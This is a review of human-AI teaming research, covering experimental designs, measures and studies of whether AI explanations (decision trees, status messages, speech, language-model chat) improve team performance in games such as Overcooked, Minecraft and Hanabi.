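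To choose the clips, Menkes and colleagues tried several scoring rules. The one they tested in their main study uses a computer model in place of the human viewer. The model learns from the clips alone to predict which action the agent takes in a given situation. The researchers then check its predictions on episodes outside the summary:

Score = average of log P(agent's actual action | situation)

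A higher score means the clips allowed better predictions. There are too many combinations of clips to test them all, so a search program repeatedly mixes good summaries to find better ones.

The study used a simulated highway and an agent with a deliberate flaw. The agent drove well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane it either only accelerated or only braked. Each of the 160 participants watched a five-episode summary with either a high or a low score. For each of ten questions, they then saw two paused driving scenes and chose the one in which they would take over. The analysis used only the five questions that had a correct answer. Participants who had seen the high-scoring summary did better (p = 0.02).

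The study compared two summaries and had no group without one, so the result supports choosing clips carefully but does not yet show that clips are better than none. Participants also had unlimited pauses, unlike people in a moving car. In an earlier pilot, people who saw a summary containing a collision tended to match it with other collision scenes, regardless of the agent's speed or lane changes. A vivid clip can thus distract from the behaviour the summary is meant to convey.

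Menkes and colleagues note that the human and the agent may each act optimally for different reward functions. But their model has only one reward function, and the agent in their experiment was just bad at driving in one lane. If the human and the agent had different goals, the human would need clips of the moments when their priorities lead to different choices. Even then, the clips would show only what the agent chooses, such as taking the fast route, and the human would have to guess why.

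### Editing the AI between rounds

A person who can stop an AI may have to stop it repeatedly for the same reason. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) let people change the AI's rules instead. They began with an example from Overcooked-AI in which a human tried to pass ingredients across a counter to save both players a lot of walking. The AI, trained on other styles of play, stood still for about 80% of the remaining time, and the pair scored 0. When the human gave up and worked separately, as the AI did, the pair scored 40.

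The researchers trained a new AI whose policy was a decision tree. Starting at the top of the tree, the AI answers yes-or-no questions about the kitchen, such as what a player is holding or whether a pot is ready. The answers lead to a leaf at the end of the tree, which gives the probability of each possible action, such as fetching an onion. On an editing screen, participants could add, remove or change questions and choose different actions or probabilities. Their trees could be up to four questions deep, with at most 16 leaves, and they could take as long as they wanted.

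Fifty people took part, ten in each of five groups. They played four rounds in each of two kitchens, and the researchers asked them to aim for the highest score in the last round.

| Group | AI | Between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Human edits | Decision tree | The participant changes the tree and sees the result |
| AI adapts | Decision tree | The AI retrains for five minutes, then the participant sees its tree |
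| Visible tree | Decision tree | The participant sees the tree, which never changes |
| Hidden tree | Decision tree | The participant sees a page that provides a pause |
| Neural network | Network trained with many kinds of partner | The participant sees a page that provides a pause |

In the first kitchen, a barrier forced the players to pass items to each other. In the second, they could work separately, but soups with mixed ingredients earned more, and the players could collect those ingredients more easily by working together. Both players always received the same score. The researchers changed the game so that the players moved at the same time, which prevented the AI's speed from dominating the result.

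Making the AI readable lowered its performance even before people played with it. In simulations with the partners they had trained with, the decision trees scored an average of 315 in the first kitchen and 171 in the second, while the neural networks scored 403 and 295. With human partners, the neural network group outscored all four groups with trees in the first kitchen. In the second kitchen, its lead over the people who edited their trees was not significant, but it did better than the other groups with trees.

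The comparison between visible and hidden trees is the most useful for studying explanations, because both groups played with the same unchanging AI. Seeing the tree brought no measurable gain in score, but with only ten people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. There may also have been little to explain, because the original trees had just two leaves in one kitchen and three in the other after the researchers removed redundant branches. Participants might have worked out the rules by playing.

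Editing helped in the second kitchen, where people who could change the tree outperformed those who could only look at it, and the editors' scores rose significantly over the four rounds. This fits the idea that an explanation becomes useful when people can act on it, but the edits both improved a weak AI and gave people a reason to understand it. Scores also rose over the rounds in the group whose AI retrained itself, though its participants edited nothing. In the first kitchen, no group improved significantly, although several editors in the last two rounds beat the best result in the neural network group.

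Even with the editor, no group came near the 408 points that two simple hand-written programs scored in the second kitchen by sharing ingredients, compared with 306 for programs that worked separately. Editing suited some people much better than others. Usability scores for the interface averaged 58, with a standard deviation of 28, and participants familiar with decision trees improved more in the second kitchen. People in the editing group found the collaboration more fluent than people with the hidden tree did, but no more fluent than people with the neural network, which participants could neither inspect nor change.

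In a game with differing goals, such as Coins, a human with an editor this powerful could delete the AI's rule for taking the human's coins, which would leave no conflict to study. An experimenter could instead let participants view the rules without changing them, or change only some. Viewing the rules would still not show participants the AI's objective, because two AIs with different weights can make the same choices and so could have identical trees.

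### Asking questions after the mission

A debrief also keeps explanations out of the game. The armed forces and medical schools use after-action reviews, in which a team goes back over an exercise to find out what went wrong and why. According to Asiala and colleagues, reserve officer instructors who tried an earlier human-AI testbed, since abandoned, found such reviews useful. The Minecraft testbed in *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* adds a language model that can answer questions.

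The human and the AI have 15 minutes to build a house to a given plan. The human plays in a web browser, so they don't need to install the game. In one version, the AI follows a decision tree and can collect materials but not place blocks, which forces the two to cooperate. Afterwards, the human watches two synchronized videos of the mission, one from each player's viewpoint. Marks on the timeline show where the AI made decisions, and a chat window beside the videos is connected to GPT-4.

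If the human notices that the AI kept chopping wood when there was already enough for the house, they can pause the video there and ask which phase of its decision tree the AI was in. With each question, the software sends GPT-4 the time shown on the video, a file describing the mission and the agents, and a record of events. GPT-4 does not see the videos. The log for the decision-tree AI includes the active branch and the selected rule, so GPT-4 can base its answer on what actually determined the action.

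An answer can still be wrong. The paper cites a study in which a language model explained a robot's behaviour from its logs clearly but not always accurately. Answers in the debrief can also omit whatever its files omit. If the AI had a private payoff that the mission file left out, a participant who asked about the AI's goal could receive a fluent answer about building the house that didn't mention the payoff.

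The tool has not yet been tested with participants. The proposed experiment would have three missions, each followed by either a debrief with the tool or no debrief, and would measure team performance and how fluently the pair works together. To test understanding directly, the experimenters could also plant errors in what the AI perceives, decides or does, then check whether participants identify the cause.

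### Running the game online

In 2023, researchers choosing a platform for such experiments mostly chose between existing games. To choose one for Sonalysts, Asiala and colleagues surveyed researchers and military experts, then reduced 289 survey entries to 23 features in eight groups. They gave the most weight to recording data and to low cost and quick development, although they overrode their formula for cost and development speed because the surveys had hardly covered them. Teams of several people, realistic tasks and tools for writing scenarios came next. Ease of adding AI agents was in the lowest group. None of the 23 features concerned whether players could see the AI's goal or overrule the AI.

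Two members of the team scored eleven testbeds, each out of 150 points. ASIST Dragon ranked first, with 101 from both raters. It had not yet launched, so they scored it on its planned features. Overcooked-AI ranked seventh with 59, partly because it allows only two players and records little data. It has still remained popular, perhaps because a small kitchen is easy to learn and rebuild.

McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, rebuilt it to demonstrate two free tools that cover the whole process. CoGrid simulates the game on a grid. At each step, it takes the players' actions, updates the game's state and calculates a separate reward for each player, so a designer can give the human and the AI different objectives. To train the AI, many copies of the game can run in parallel on a graphics processor, at up to 5.6 million steps per second with 1,024 copies. A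 slower version of the same game runs in a web browser.

Multi-User Gymnasium turns the simulation into an experiment. The researcher arranges a series of scenes, such as instructions, a waiting room, the game and a survey, and can randomise their order. The software assigns keys to actions, matches players and runs the AI. The researcher also writes the function that fills the score display, so the same game could show participants their own score, the AI's or both.

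Network delay is a problem when the game has to respond many times a second. If the simulation runs on a central server, each key press has to travel to the server and the new state back. Multi-User Gymnasium can run the game in the participant's browser, which removes this delay for a person playing alone with an AI. With two people, each browser runs its own copy of the game, and the copies must be kept in sync.

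The software handles network delay with rollback, a method from online fighting games. At 30 frames a second, a message that takes 100 milliseconds arrives three frames late. The browser continues without waiting for it, assuming that the other player is repeating their last action. If the message shows that they did something else, the browser returns to the last confirmed state and quickly replays the missing frames with the correct action. This works only if the game always produces the same result from the same starting state, actions and random seed. Smooth play matters in an experiment on trust because participants could mistake a slow connection for a hesitant partner.

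By default, the software records the sequence of states and actions, and researchers can add their own measurements whenever a round starts, a player joins or the game advances a step. In McDonald and Gonzalez's demonstration, the 23 people whose data they kept from the human-AI study did not significantly improve their team's score over 20 rounds of the soup game, but they delivered a growing share of the soups, according to the logs. The AI could do most of the work itself, so the team's score did not reflect this change in how the pair divided it.

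Multi-User Gymnasium has no built-in chat, so the human and the AI can communicate only through their actions in the game. A researcher could probably add one-way messages from the AI to the part of the screen that shows the score, but would have to build a chat to let participants question the AI about its goals or negotiate with it.

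## How do researchers decide whether an explanation helped the team?

Suppose players in the route game finish with more health once the AI starts showing its weights. The weights may have helped them decide when to overrule the AI. But they may have looked at the map more carefully because a message appeared, or they may have had more practice by then. An experimenter has to rule out these alternatives before concluding that the explanation helped.

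### Separating content from attention

In the basic comparison, two groups play the same game with the same AI, but only one group sees the explanation. Paleja and colleagues, for example, showed the AI's decision tree to one group and hid it from the other. Assigning people at random makes the groups similar on average in skill and experience.

A third group should get a control message of the same length, shown at the same moments, that leaves out the AI's reasons. In the route game, the explanation might be "I chose the fast route because I care four times as much about time as about health." The control might be "I chose the fast route, which is the one marked in blue on the left of your map."

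Suppose the group with no message averages 60 points, the control group 55 and the explanation group 62. The explanation group scores 2 points more than the group with no message and 7 more than the control group. Reading any message therefore lowers scores by 5 points, and the explanation's content raises them by 7. A designer who saw only the 2-point gain might drop the explanation, even though a shorter version could keep most of the benefit. If the control group had also averaged 62, the AI's reasons would have added nothing.

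Each person could instead play both with and without the explanation, so that differences between people don't affect the comparison. But someone who has read the AI's weights still knows them after the panel disappears, so the rounds without the explanation would have to come first. Any improvement could then be due to practice. Separate groups avoid this problem but need more participants.

### Varying the goals as well

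To test whether differing goals change the effect of an explanation, an experimenter has to vary both the goals and the explanation. This takes four groups and is called a two-by-two design. The table gives invented average scores for the human player.

| | No explanation | Explanation | Effect of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared goal | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Divergent goals | 40 | 42 | +2 |

Here the explanation helps much less when goals differ. The main result is the 8-point difference between the two effects, which statisticians call an interaction. An experimenter who ran only the bottom row would see a small benefit and couldn't tell whether the differing goals or a badly written explanation kept it small. An experimenter who ran only the two groups with explanations would find an 18-point gap, but 10 of those points would be there without any explanation.

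No published experiment with a human-AI game appears to have run all four groups. Peled and colleagues varied whether their agent disclosed its goal, but the players' interests always conflicted. Paleja and colleagues varied whether people saw the AI's rules, but both players always received the same score.

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing explanations when goals conflict, though it used a fact-checking task rather than a game. One version of its chatbot corrected errors as the user wanted. A second also gave sources, a simple kind of explanation. A third corrected errors but also simplified the text, which conflicted with the user's goal. The study did not include a chatbot that simplified the text and gave its reasons.

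Without a complete two-by-two experiment, researchers who want to know whether divergent goals matter have to compare separate studies, which also differ in their games, agents and participants. An experimenter could create all four groups in the route game by changing only the AI's weights and whether players saw them. Changing the weights also changes the AI's behavior, so it would help to include rounds with an injury risk below 10%, in which both versions of the AI take the fast route.

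### Choosing a measure when payoffs differ

If both players receive the same score, the experimenter can compare that score between groups with and without the explanation. If they have separate scores, an explanation can improve one measure of joint performance and worsen another. For example, if the human and the AI each earn 6 points without an explanation, but the human earns 3 and the AI 11 with one, the total rises from 12 to 14 while the lower of the two scores falls from 6 to 3.

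| Measure | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Human's points | 6 | 3 |
| AI's points | 6 | 11 |
| Sum | 12 | 14 |
| Product | 36 | 33 |
| Points of the worse-off player | 6 | 3 |

By the sum, the explanation helped the team. By the product it did slight harm, and the worse-off player lost half of their points.

The sum of the two scores depends on how many AI points equal one human point, and there is often no natural answer. If the designer had given the AI half as many points for the same achievements, its score would have risen from 3 to 5.5, and the sum would have fallen from 9 to 8.5 instead of rising from 12 to 14. The product of the two scores falls by about 8% under either scoring rule.

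Bargaining theorists often score a deal by multiplying the players' gains over what each would get without it. If each player could earn 2 points alone, the explanation lowers this product from 16 to 9. If the human could earn 4 points alone, the explanation leaves them worse off than working alone.

The choice of measure also depends on who receives the AI's points. If nobody does, an experimenter might reasonably count only the human's score. Experimenters should choose the measure before seeing the data, so that they can't pick the one that favours the explanation. If they publish both players' scores, readers can calculate the other measures.

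Gyevnar and Towers also suggest counting conflicts, such as two players attempting the same subtask or blocking each other's way. They consider this measure practical but hard to apply. If the players have different goals, the count is also ambiguous, because conflicts can disappear when the human gives in.

### Better than either partner alone

A team that beats the human alone may still do worse than the AI alone. To establish complementary performance, meaning that the team beats both, researchers have to measure the human, the AI and the team on the same task. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) reviewed studies in which explanations had raised the team's accuracy and found that the AI would almost always have done better alone. In one study, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, but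 the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the AI is this much more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with the AI more often will raise their score, even if it tells them nothing useful.

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Participants earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. Those judging reviews earned an extra bonus if their accuracy exceeded 90%, which they could not achieve by copying the AI.

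Every assisted group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that supported the recommendation and, in some versions, the words against it. For the logic questions, it was a short argument written by a person. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% with the recommendation and confidence, which was better than either people or the AI did alone. When the supporting words were also highlighted, people scored 88%, which was not a significant difference. Explanations did not significantly improve scores on the other tasks either.

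The averages hid two opposite effects on the beer reviews and logic questions. Explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. If an AI is right 84% of the time, a loss of 10.5 percentage points in accuracy when it is wrong cancels out a gain of 2 points when it is right. On the book reviews, however, people shown the explanation were 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong, possibly because most of its mistakes were easy to spot.

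The AI in this experiment had no goal of its own, and people could take their time. When goals differ, experimenters can still make the same kind of split by separating the rounds in which the AI's proposal serves the human from those in which it doesn't. If an explanation makes people accept both kinds of proposal more often, it persuades them without helping them choose.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It expressed each result in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary, to make different tasks comparable. Human-AI pairs beat humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of the better partner working alone. AI explanations made no significant difference to either comparison.

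That finding is limited because it comes from comparing experiments that differed in many other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues had too few studies to tell whether explanations helped with some kinds of AI and not others. It also provides little evidence about games, because about 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options, and the analysis left out tasks that one partner could not do alone. In the kitchen with a barrier, for example, a player working alone would have no score to compare.

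A later reanalysis of the same data, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), suggests that feedback may matter. The few studies that told people how their decisions turned out tended to find that the person and the AI did better together than either did alone, especially when the AI also gave explanations. This makes sense, because people can't learn which explanations to distrust unless they find out when the AI was wrong. However, Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer and still found no benefit from explanations.

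### What participants report

Scores don't measure everything that matters to a team. A person may reach the same score with much more effort, or may refuse to work with the AI again. Researchers therefore ask participants to rate their trust in the AI, their mental workload, their satisfaction and how cooperative the AI seemed. These ratings can mislead when researchers treat them as evidence of better teamwork. In the beer review task, 70% of the people who saw the most carefully prepared explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

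Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, tested how closely players' ratings follow the score in Hanabi. In this cooperative card game, players build sequences of cards without seeing their own hands and communicate only through a limited set of hints. Each of the 241 participants played four games with each of two AI partners from a pool of eight, and received an extra dollar for each point of their average score. After the four games with each partner, they rated the partnership on teamwork, trust, predictability and whether the players understood each other's intentions.

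The correlation between score and rating was 0.35, but it fell to 0.20 when the researchers excluded a partner that moved at random, which means the score accounted for only about 4% of the variation in the remaining ratings. With that partner excluded, how often an AI made the obvious blunder of throwing away a card it knew it could play was an equally weak predictor of ratings, with a correlation of −0.20. Each one-point increase in the percentage of such moves was associated with a rating 9 points lower, out of 35, but the remaining partners made them less than 1% of the time in games with other AIs. An explanation could therefore improve ratings by making strange moves look sensible, even if the team scored no more points.

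Attig and colleagues have developed two questionnaires for this kind of judgement. One covers the AI's behaviour, such as whether it made its goals clear. The other covers how far the pair felt like a team and what each member contributed. They tested the questionnaires with 409 people in three studies: a Hanabi experiment, the fact-checking task and a survey of drivers who used a trip planner for electric cars.

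In Hanabi, people rated human partners 4.1 out of 6 for cooperativeness, an agent with hand-written rules 3.7, and an agent trained by trial and error 2.4. Yet they rated their own contribution between 4.5 and 4.7 whichever partner they had. Questions about putting the shared goal before one's own worked badly because Hanabi players have only the shared goal. These questions could be the most informative ones in a mixed-motive game.

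The fact-checking study included the chatbot that simplified the text against the user's wishes. People's answers to the questions about its cooperativeness were highly consistent with one another, so the questions appear to measure a single overall impression. But this doesn't show that the impression reflects the conflict of goals. The researchers removed a question about whether the partner realised that the two had different approaches to the goal, because it fitted poorly with the others. They haven't yet tested whether high ratings go with better task performance.

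People can also misjudge which partner caused a bad result. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), players commanded five aircraft in a naval battle. One AI advised them on defence and another on attack. Both often gave poor advice, but the timing of the defence affected the score more. The defence adviser tended to recommend sending several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived, but players did better sending them later and a few at a time.

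After losing, players often delayed their attacks, contrary to the attack adviser's approach, without correcting their defence. Parakh and Feigh interpret this as players blaming the wrong adviser. The evidence comes from only 26 people, and the researchers inferred blame from players' choices without analysing their questionnaire answers. Their main analysis used only pairs of games where the player kept the same defence, so it couldn't show whether players generally preferred to change their attack. A second analysis that allowed some changes in defence found the same move towards later attacks.

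If people do misplace blame in this way, a fall in trust after a lost game may be weak evidence about the adviser or its explanations. Experimenters can test understanding more directly by asking participants to choose the AI's goal from a list, as Gyevnar and Towers propose. This requires several agents trained to pursue different goals, and it doesn't work if the explanation states the goal, because participants can repeat it. In the route game, the experimenter could instead ask which route the AI would take at a risk level that players had not seen.

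### How many participants are enough

Players' scores vary for many reasons, so a small study can easily miss a real effect. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. With two equal groups and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the smallest difference they can detect with that power is roughly:

Detectable difference = 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations

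A study with two groups of 12 people each can reliably detect a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations or more, and one with two groups of 93 can detect about 0.4 or more. If scores in a game have a standard deviation of 20 points, the smaller study would reliably detect only gains of about 23 points or more, and the larger one gains of about 8 or more. Having each person play more rounds makes their average more precise, but it can't replace recruiting more people, because players differ in skill.

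A non-significant result is therefore stronger evidence against a benefit in some studies than in others. Bansal and colleagues had at least 93 people in each group on the review tasks. Accuracy on the beer reviews had a standard deviation of 5 to 6 percentage points, so they could probably have detected a difference of a little over 2 points. That makes their non-significant result fairly good evidence against a large benefit in that task. Paleja and colleagues had ten people per group and could reliably detect only differences of about 1.25 standard deviations or more, so their non-significant result for the visible tree rules out much less.

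A two-by-two experiment needs even more people because the researcher compares two differences, each with its own uncertainty. Detecting an interaction of 0.4 standard deviations would take about 186 people in each of four groups, or 744 in total. Detecting a simple effect of the same size would take two groups of 93, a quarter as many people. The large sample required may be one reason why nobody seems to have run the full design.

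### From simple agents to language models

Most of the AI partners in these experiments were simple by the standards of 2026. The Hanabi agents followed hand-written rules or used small trained networks. The fact-checking chatbot ran on GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024. The 2024 meta-analysis covered experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with AI that didn't generate text or images.

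Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the results. Their 420 papers overlap very little with the earlier set. Human-AI pairs again did better than humans alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the pairs again did worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The overall pattern therefore held despite a large change in technology, although the analysis covers only peer-reviewed work, which lags behind the newest models.

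The result for explanations did change in the new data, where people gained more from working with an AI when it explained itself (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because experiments with explanations may also differ in other ways from those without. They measured the gain against humans working alone, so an explanation that merely persuaded people to follow a more accurate AI would increase it, as in the hotel-review study.

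Findings that depend mainly on people are the most likely to carry over to current agents, because readers still have limited attention and a convincing argument can still lead them to accept bad advice. Findings that depend on the agent's skill are less likely to carry over. In the 2024 meta-analysis, human-AI pairs outperformed both partners working alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was better than the AI, but did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A study done when people were better at a task may therefore be a poor guide once AI is better at it.

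Language models also make it harder to keep the AI the same for players who see explanations and players who don't. If an agent follows hand-written rules, the experimenter can show players the rule behind an action without affecting what the agent does. A language model that has to state its reasons before acting may choose a different action, so the AI could behave differently in the two groups. To avoid this, the experimenter can have the model write its reasons in every round and hide them from half of the participants.

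## Do explanations raise the team's score when the goal is shared?

Nobody seems to have run the full two-by-two experiment, so the evidence on shared goals comes from separate studies. In these studies, the human and the AI earn the same score, so a useful explanation should improve their coordination. For example, they might stop duplicating work or get out of each other's way sooner. Most of the studies found no such improvement. In one, explanations helped the less skilled players but slowed the skilled ones. In another, the teams that exchanged no messages scored highest.

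### A house in Minecraft

The clearest benefit and the clearest harm of explanations both come from *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*. In its experiment, a human and an AI had to build a four-level house of 89 parts as quickly as possible. The AI could gather materials and craft some of the parts but couldn't place them, so the human did all the building. They exchanged materials through a shared chest. The human couldn't send the AI messages but could see the game from the AI's viewpoint.

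The AI followed two small decision trees, which the researchers wrote by hand. It used one to guess what the human was doing and the other to choose its own next job based on that guess. The researchers compared three displays: no explanation, a status explanation that gave the current result in a short phrase, and the decision tree with the active branch highlighted.

They first tested whether the explanations improved people's understanding. 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display, without playing themselves. Every two minutes, the software interrupted them with questions about what was happening, how the AI was making its decisions and what it would do next. The explanations made no difference to people's answers about what was happening, presumably because they could already see both players' screens. Both explanations helped people understand the AI's decisions,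 but only the tree helped them predict its actions.

The researchers tested whether the tree, which had led to better predictions, also led to the fastest building. They recruited 30 people with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft. Each person built the house alone, then three times with the AI, using each display once in random order. Their solo times fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices.

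Novices finished sooner with the status explanation than with the tree or no explanation, and the tree gave them no measurable benefit. Experts took longer with explanations than without them. They were also slower when the display included the AI's guess about them as well as its choice of job.

The researchers think reading the explanation panel distracted the experts from building. The AI was already cooperative, so an experienced player could probably anticipate what it would do. Novices had more to learn from a short phrase, but a whole tree may have been too much to study while playing. This account fits the results, but the researchers divided the participants into experts and novices only after looking at their building times, and both groups were small. Testing the effect of expertise requires a larger study that defines the groups in advance.

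Participants rated the AI as more intelligent and felt closer to it when they could see the tree, although it was running the same program and the tree had not made either group build faster.

### Showing people what the AI thinks they want

Some of the Minecraft players saw the AI's guess about them in addition to its own plans. Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025) studied this kind of guess by itself in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*. In their game, the human controls a worker who has to reach one of four numbered stations on a grid. The AI controls a fetcher, which must bring the right tool for that station but doesn't know which one the worker is heading for. The score is the number of steps until the fetcher joins the worker there, so a lower score is better. The worker can help by choosing a path that makes the destination clear early.

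The fetcher assigns each of the four stations a probability. Whenever the worker steps away from a station, the fetcher multiplies that station's probability by 0.05, then rescales all four to add up to 1. It commits to a station once its probability exceeds 0.95. Suppose the stations are in the four corners, all equally likely at first, and the worker starts in the middle and heads for the top right.

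| Worker's step | Top left | Bottom left | Top right | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Right | 2.4% | 2.4% | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| Up | 4.5% | 0.2% | 90.7% | 4.5% |
| Right | 0.2% | 0.01% | just over 95% | 4.8% |

After the first step, the two stations on the right are equally likely. If a move would bring the fetcher closer to both tools, it makes that move. Otherwise it waits. By the third step, the top-right station's probability is high enough for the fetcher to commit to it. If the worker had instead walked all the way to the right before turning up, the tie would have lasted longer. No station's probability ever reaches zero, so the fetcher can recover if the worker takes a misleading step.

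Amitai and colleagues recruited 313 people online and analysed the results of 279, who each played four scenarios three times. One group could always see which stations the fetcher still considered possible, a second could see them by pressing a button, and a third never saw them. The groups did not differ significantly in the number of steps (F = 0.036, p = 0.965), the time taken, satisfaction or mental workload. F compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, and chance alone tends to produce values around 1, so 0.036 means that the groups' average step counts were almost identical. People who pressed the button more often did no better than those who rarely did.

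Participants did describe their play differently depending on whether they saw the fetcher's guess. Among those who always saw it, 49% mentioned trying to influence it, for example by steering it towards the right toolbox. Among those who never saw it, 36% said the fetcher's behaviour was confusing. Amitai and colleagues conclude that sharing the guess improved how people perceived the collaboration, but the satisfaction scores don't support this. The percentages come from an analysis by ChatGPT-4o, which the first author checked, and no one tested whether the differences could be due to chance. Some people seem to have changed their strategy, but the new strategies did not save steps.

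### Speech and text in the kitchen

The fetcher game counts steps, so participants could stop to think. Overcooked-AI gives players much less time. Two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. They can block each other, so even two good players can waste time if they choose the same route or the same job.

Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, used a kitchen with a circular path around a central counter. Their two-level AI had a Manager component that chose one of twelve subtasks, such as picking up an onion or serving a soup, and a Worker component that turned the choice into individual moves. The subtask names make sense to a human cook, so the software could turn the Manager's current choice directly into a status explanation, without a second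 model to infer the AI's reasons afterwards.

The Manager made a new choice at every step of the game, or ten times a second. When the researchers tried showing every choice to eight graduate students, the messages came too fast to be useful. They therefore limited the messages to four situations:

- The human was blocking the AI's way.
- The AI had chosen a subtask needed to complete or serve a soup.
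- The AI had walked a set distance since its last message.
- The AI had switched to a different subtask.

The software also waited at least six seconds between messages. One group read them at the bottom of the screen, another heard a synthetic voice speak the same words, and a third group got no messages. The analysis covered 38 people, who each played four 80-second sessions.

| | No explanation | Text | Speech |
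|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Average score | 125 | 113 | 116 |
| Improvement per session | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Felt bond with the AI (1–7) | 4.7 | 4.3 | 3.2 |

The group without explanations scored highest on average, but not significantly higher than the other two groups combined (p = 0.14). Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt faster, since scores improved more from session to session with text explanations than with none, and most with spoken ones. These differences weren't significant either, and a group can also improve faster because it started lower. If the scores in the table are averages over all four sessions, the trend lines rise from about 118 to 132 points without explanations and from about 100 to 128 with them, so people with explanations would have been catching up. The messages may have distracted them at first, or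 those groups may have started with weaker players.

The effect of speech on the bond people felt is more reliable, because it remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing 13 ratings. They argue that people hear a spoken intention as a commitment, but the Manager could drop that intention a tenth of a second later. One person in the speech group expected to become more synchronised with the AI but scored 120 every time and felt increasingly blocked by it.

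Written messages may have avoided this effect partly because people overlooked them. One participant noticed them only in the last session. Another, who did pay attention, complained that the AI kept announcing one thing and doing another. The voice may also have caused the effect, because its quality depended on the participant's browser. The experiment therefore shows that these spoken messages had a negative effect but can't establish why.

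### A language model that can talk

The kitchen AI could only announce its current subtask. *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested a teammate that could write its own messages. The teammate used GPT-4o mini, which was too slow to control every move, so hand-written rules handled the routine work. The model reviewed the plan every 25 game steps and whenever the human sent a message.

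The task was to make three kinds of burger. The researchers gave the burgers overlapping ingredients to make communication useful, since a player who saw the AI fetch bread couldn't tell which burger it was making. The AI could announce its intentions in messages of fewer than ten words, for example by naming the burger it was about to prepare. Humans replied using buttons for set phrases, such as a request for a particular ingredient.

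The 68 participants were divided among four groups, and each person played three games with each of two versions of the AI. Only one version regularly summarised the human's habits and apparent plans and adjusted its behaviour to them. The table averages participants' best scores over the two versions.

| Who could send messages | Average best score |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 179 |
| Human only | 172 |
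| AI only | 169 |
| Both | 164 |

Zhang and colleagues found that who could send messages significantly affected performance, with two-way communication giving the lowest scores. The most relevant comparison for explanations is between the group in which only the AI sent messages and the group with no messages. The first group scored 10 points lower, but that is less than half a standard deviation, and the groups had only 17 and 18 people, so this result alone is weak evidence that the AI's messages hurt performance.

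Most people who received messages said they had trouble paying attention to them and watched the AI's actions instead. Some found the messages useful for avoiding jobs that the AI had already started. People who could send messages complained about the extra work, but most sent fewer than one per game, so clicking to send them can't have taken much time. Reading the AI's messages or deciding whether to reply may have taken more.

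The version that modelled the human did not raise the score either, although people felt that it understood them better. In earlier tests with a simple program as the partner, this version had averaged 136 points, compared with 116 for the other. The advantage may have disappeared with people because they adapted to whichever version they had, which the simple program could not do.

### Making intentions visible through movement

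If players watch the AI's moves more closely than its messages, the moves could convey its intentions. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* tests this in the grid game where the human and the AI must reach goals of the same type without colliding. They can't exchange messages, so the human has to infer the AI's goal from its moves, much as the fetcher infers the worker's goal.

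The researchers represent this inference with Bayes' rule:

Belief in a goal ∝ earlier belief × probability of the AI's step if it has that goal

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the beliefs still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the human thinks the AI is equally likely to be heading for a star or a triangle. If a typical player would take a certain step half the time whichever shape they were heading for, seeing the AI take it doesn't change the human's belief. If a typical player would take another step 40% of the time when heading for the star but only 5% when heading for the triangle, seeing that step raises the belief in the star to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05), or 89%. An AI heading for the star can therefore make its goal clearer by taking the second step early, even if the route is slightly longer.

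This works only if the AI knows what a typical player would do. In games played by 190 people, the assumption that people take the shortest path predicted only 45% of their moves. A neural network trained on people's play predicted 79% of the moves set aside for testing. The researchers then trained AIs that earned a bonus for making their goal easy to infer.

In a separate experiment, 300 people watched recordings of four to eight actions and chose which of two goals each player was heading for. When the AI was not trained to reveal its goal, they were right about 55% to 60% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. They did significantly better with the AIs that were trained to do so, and best with the one that used the learned model of human play.

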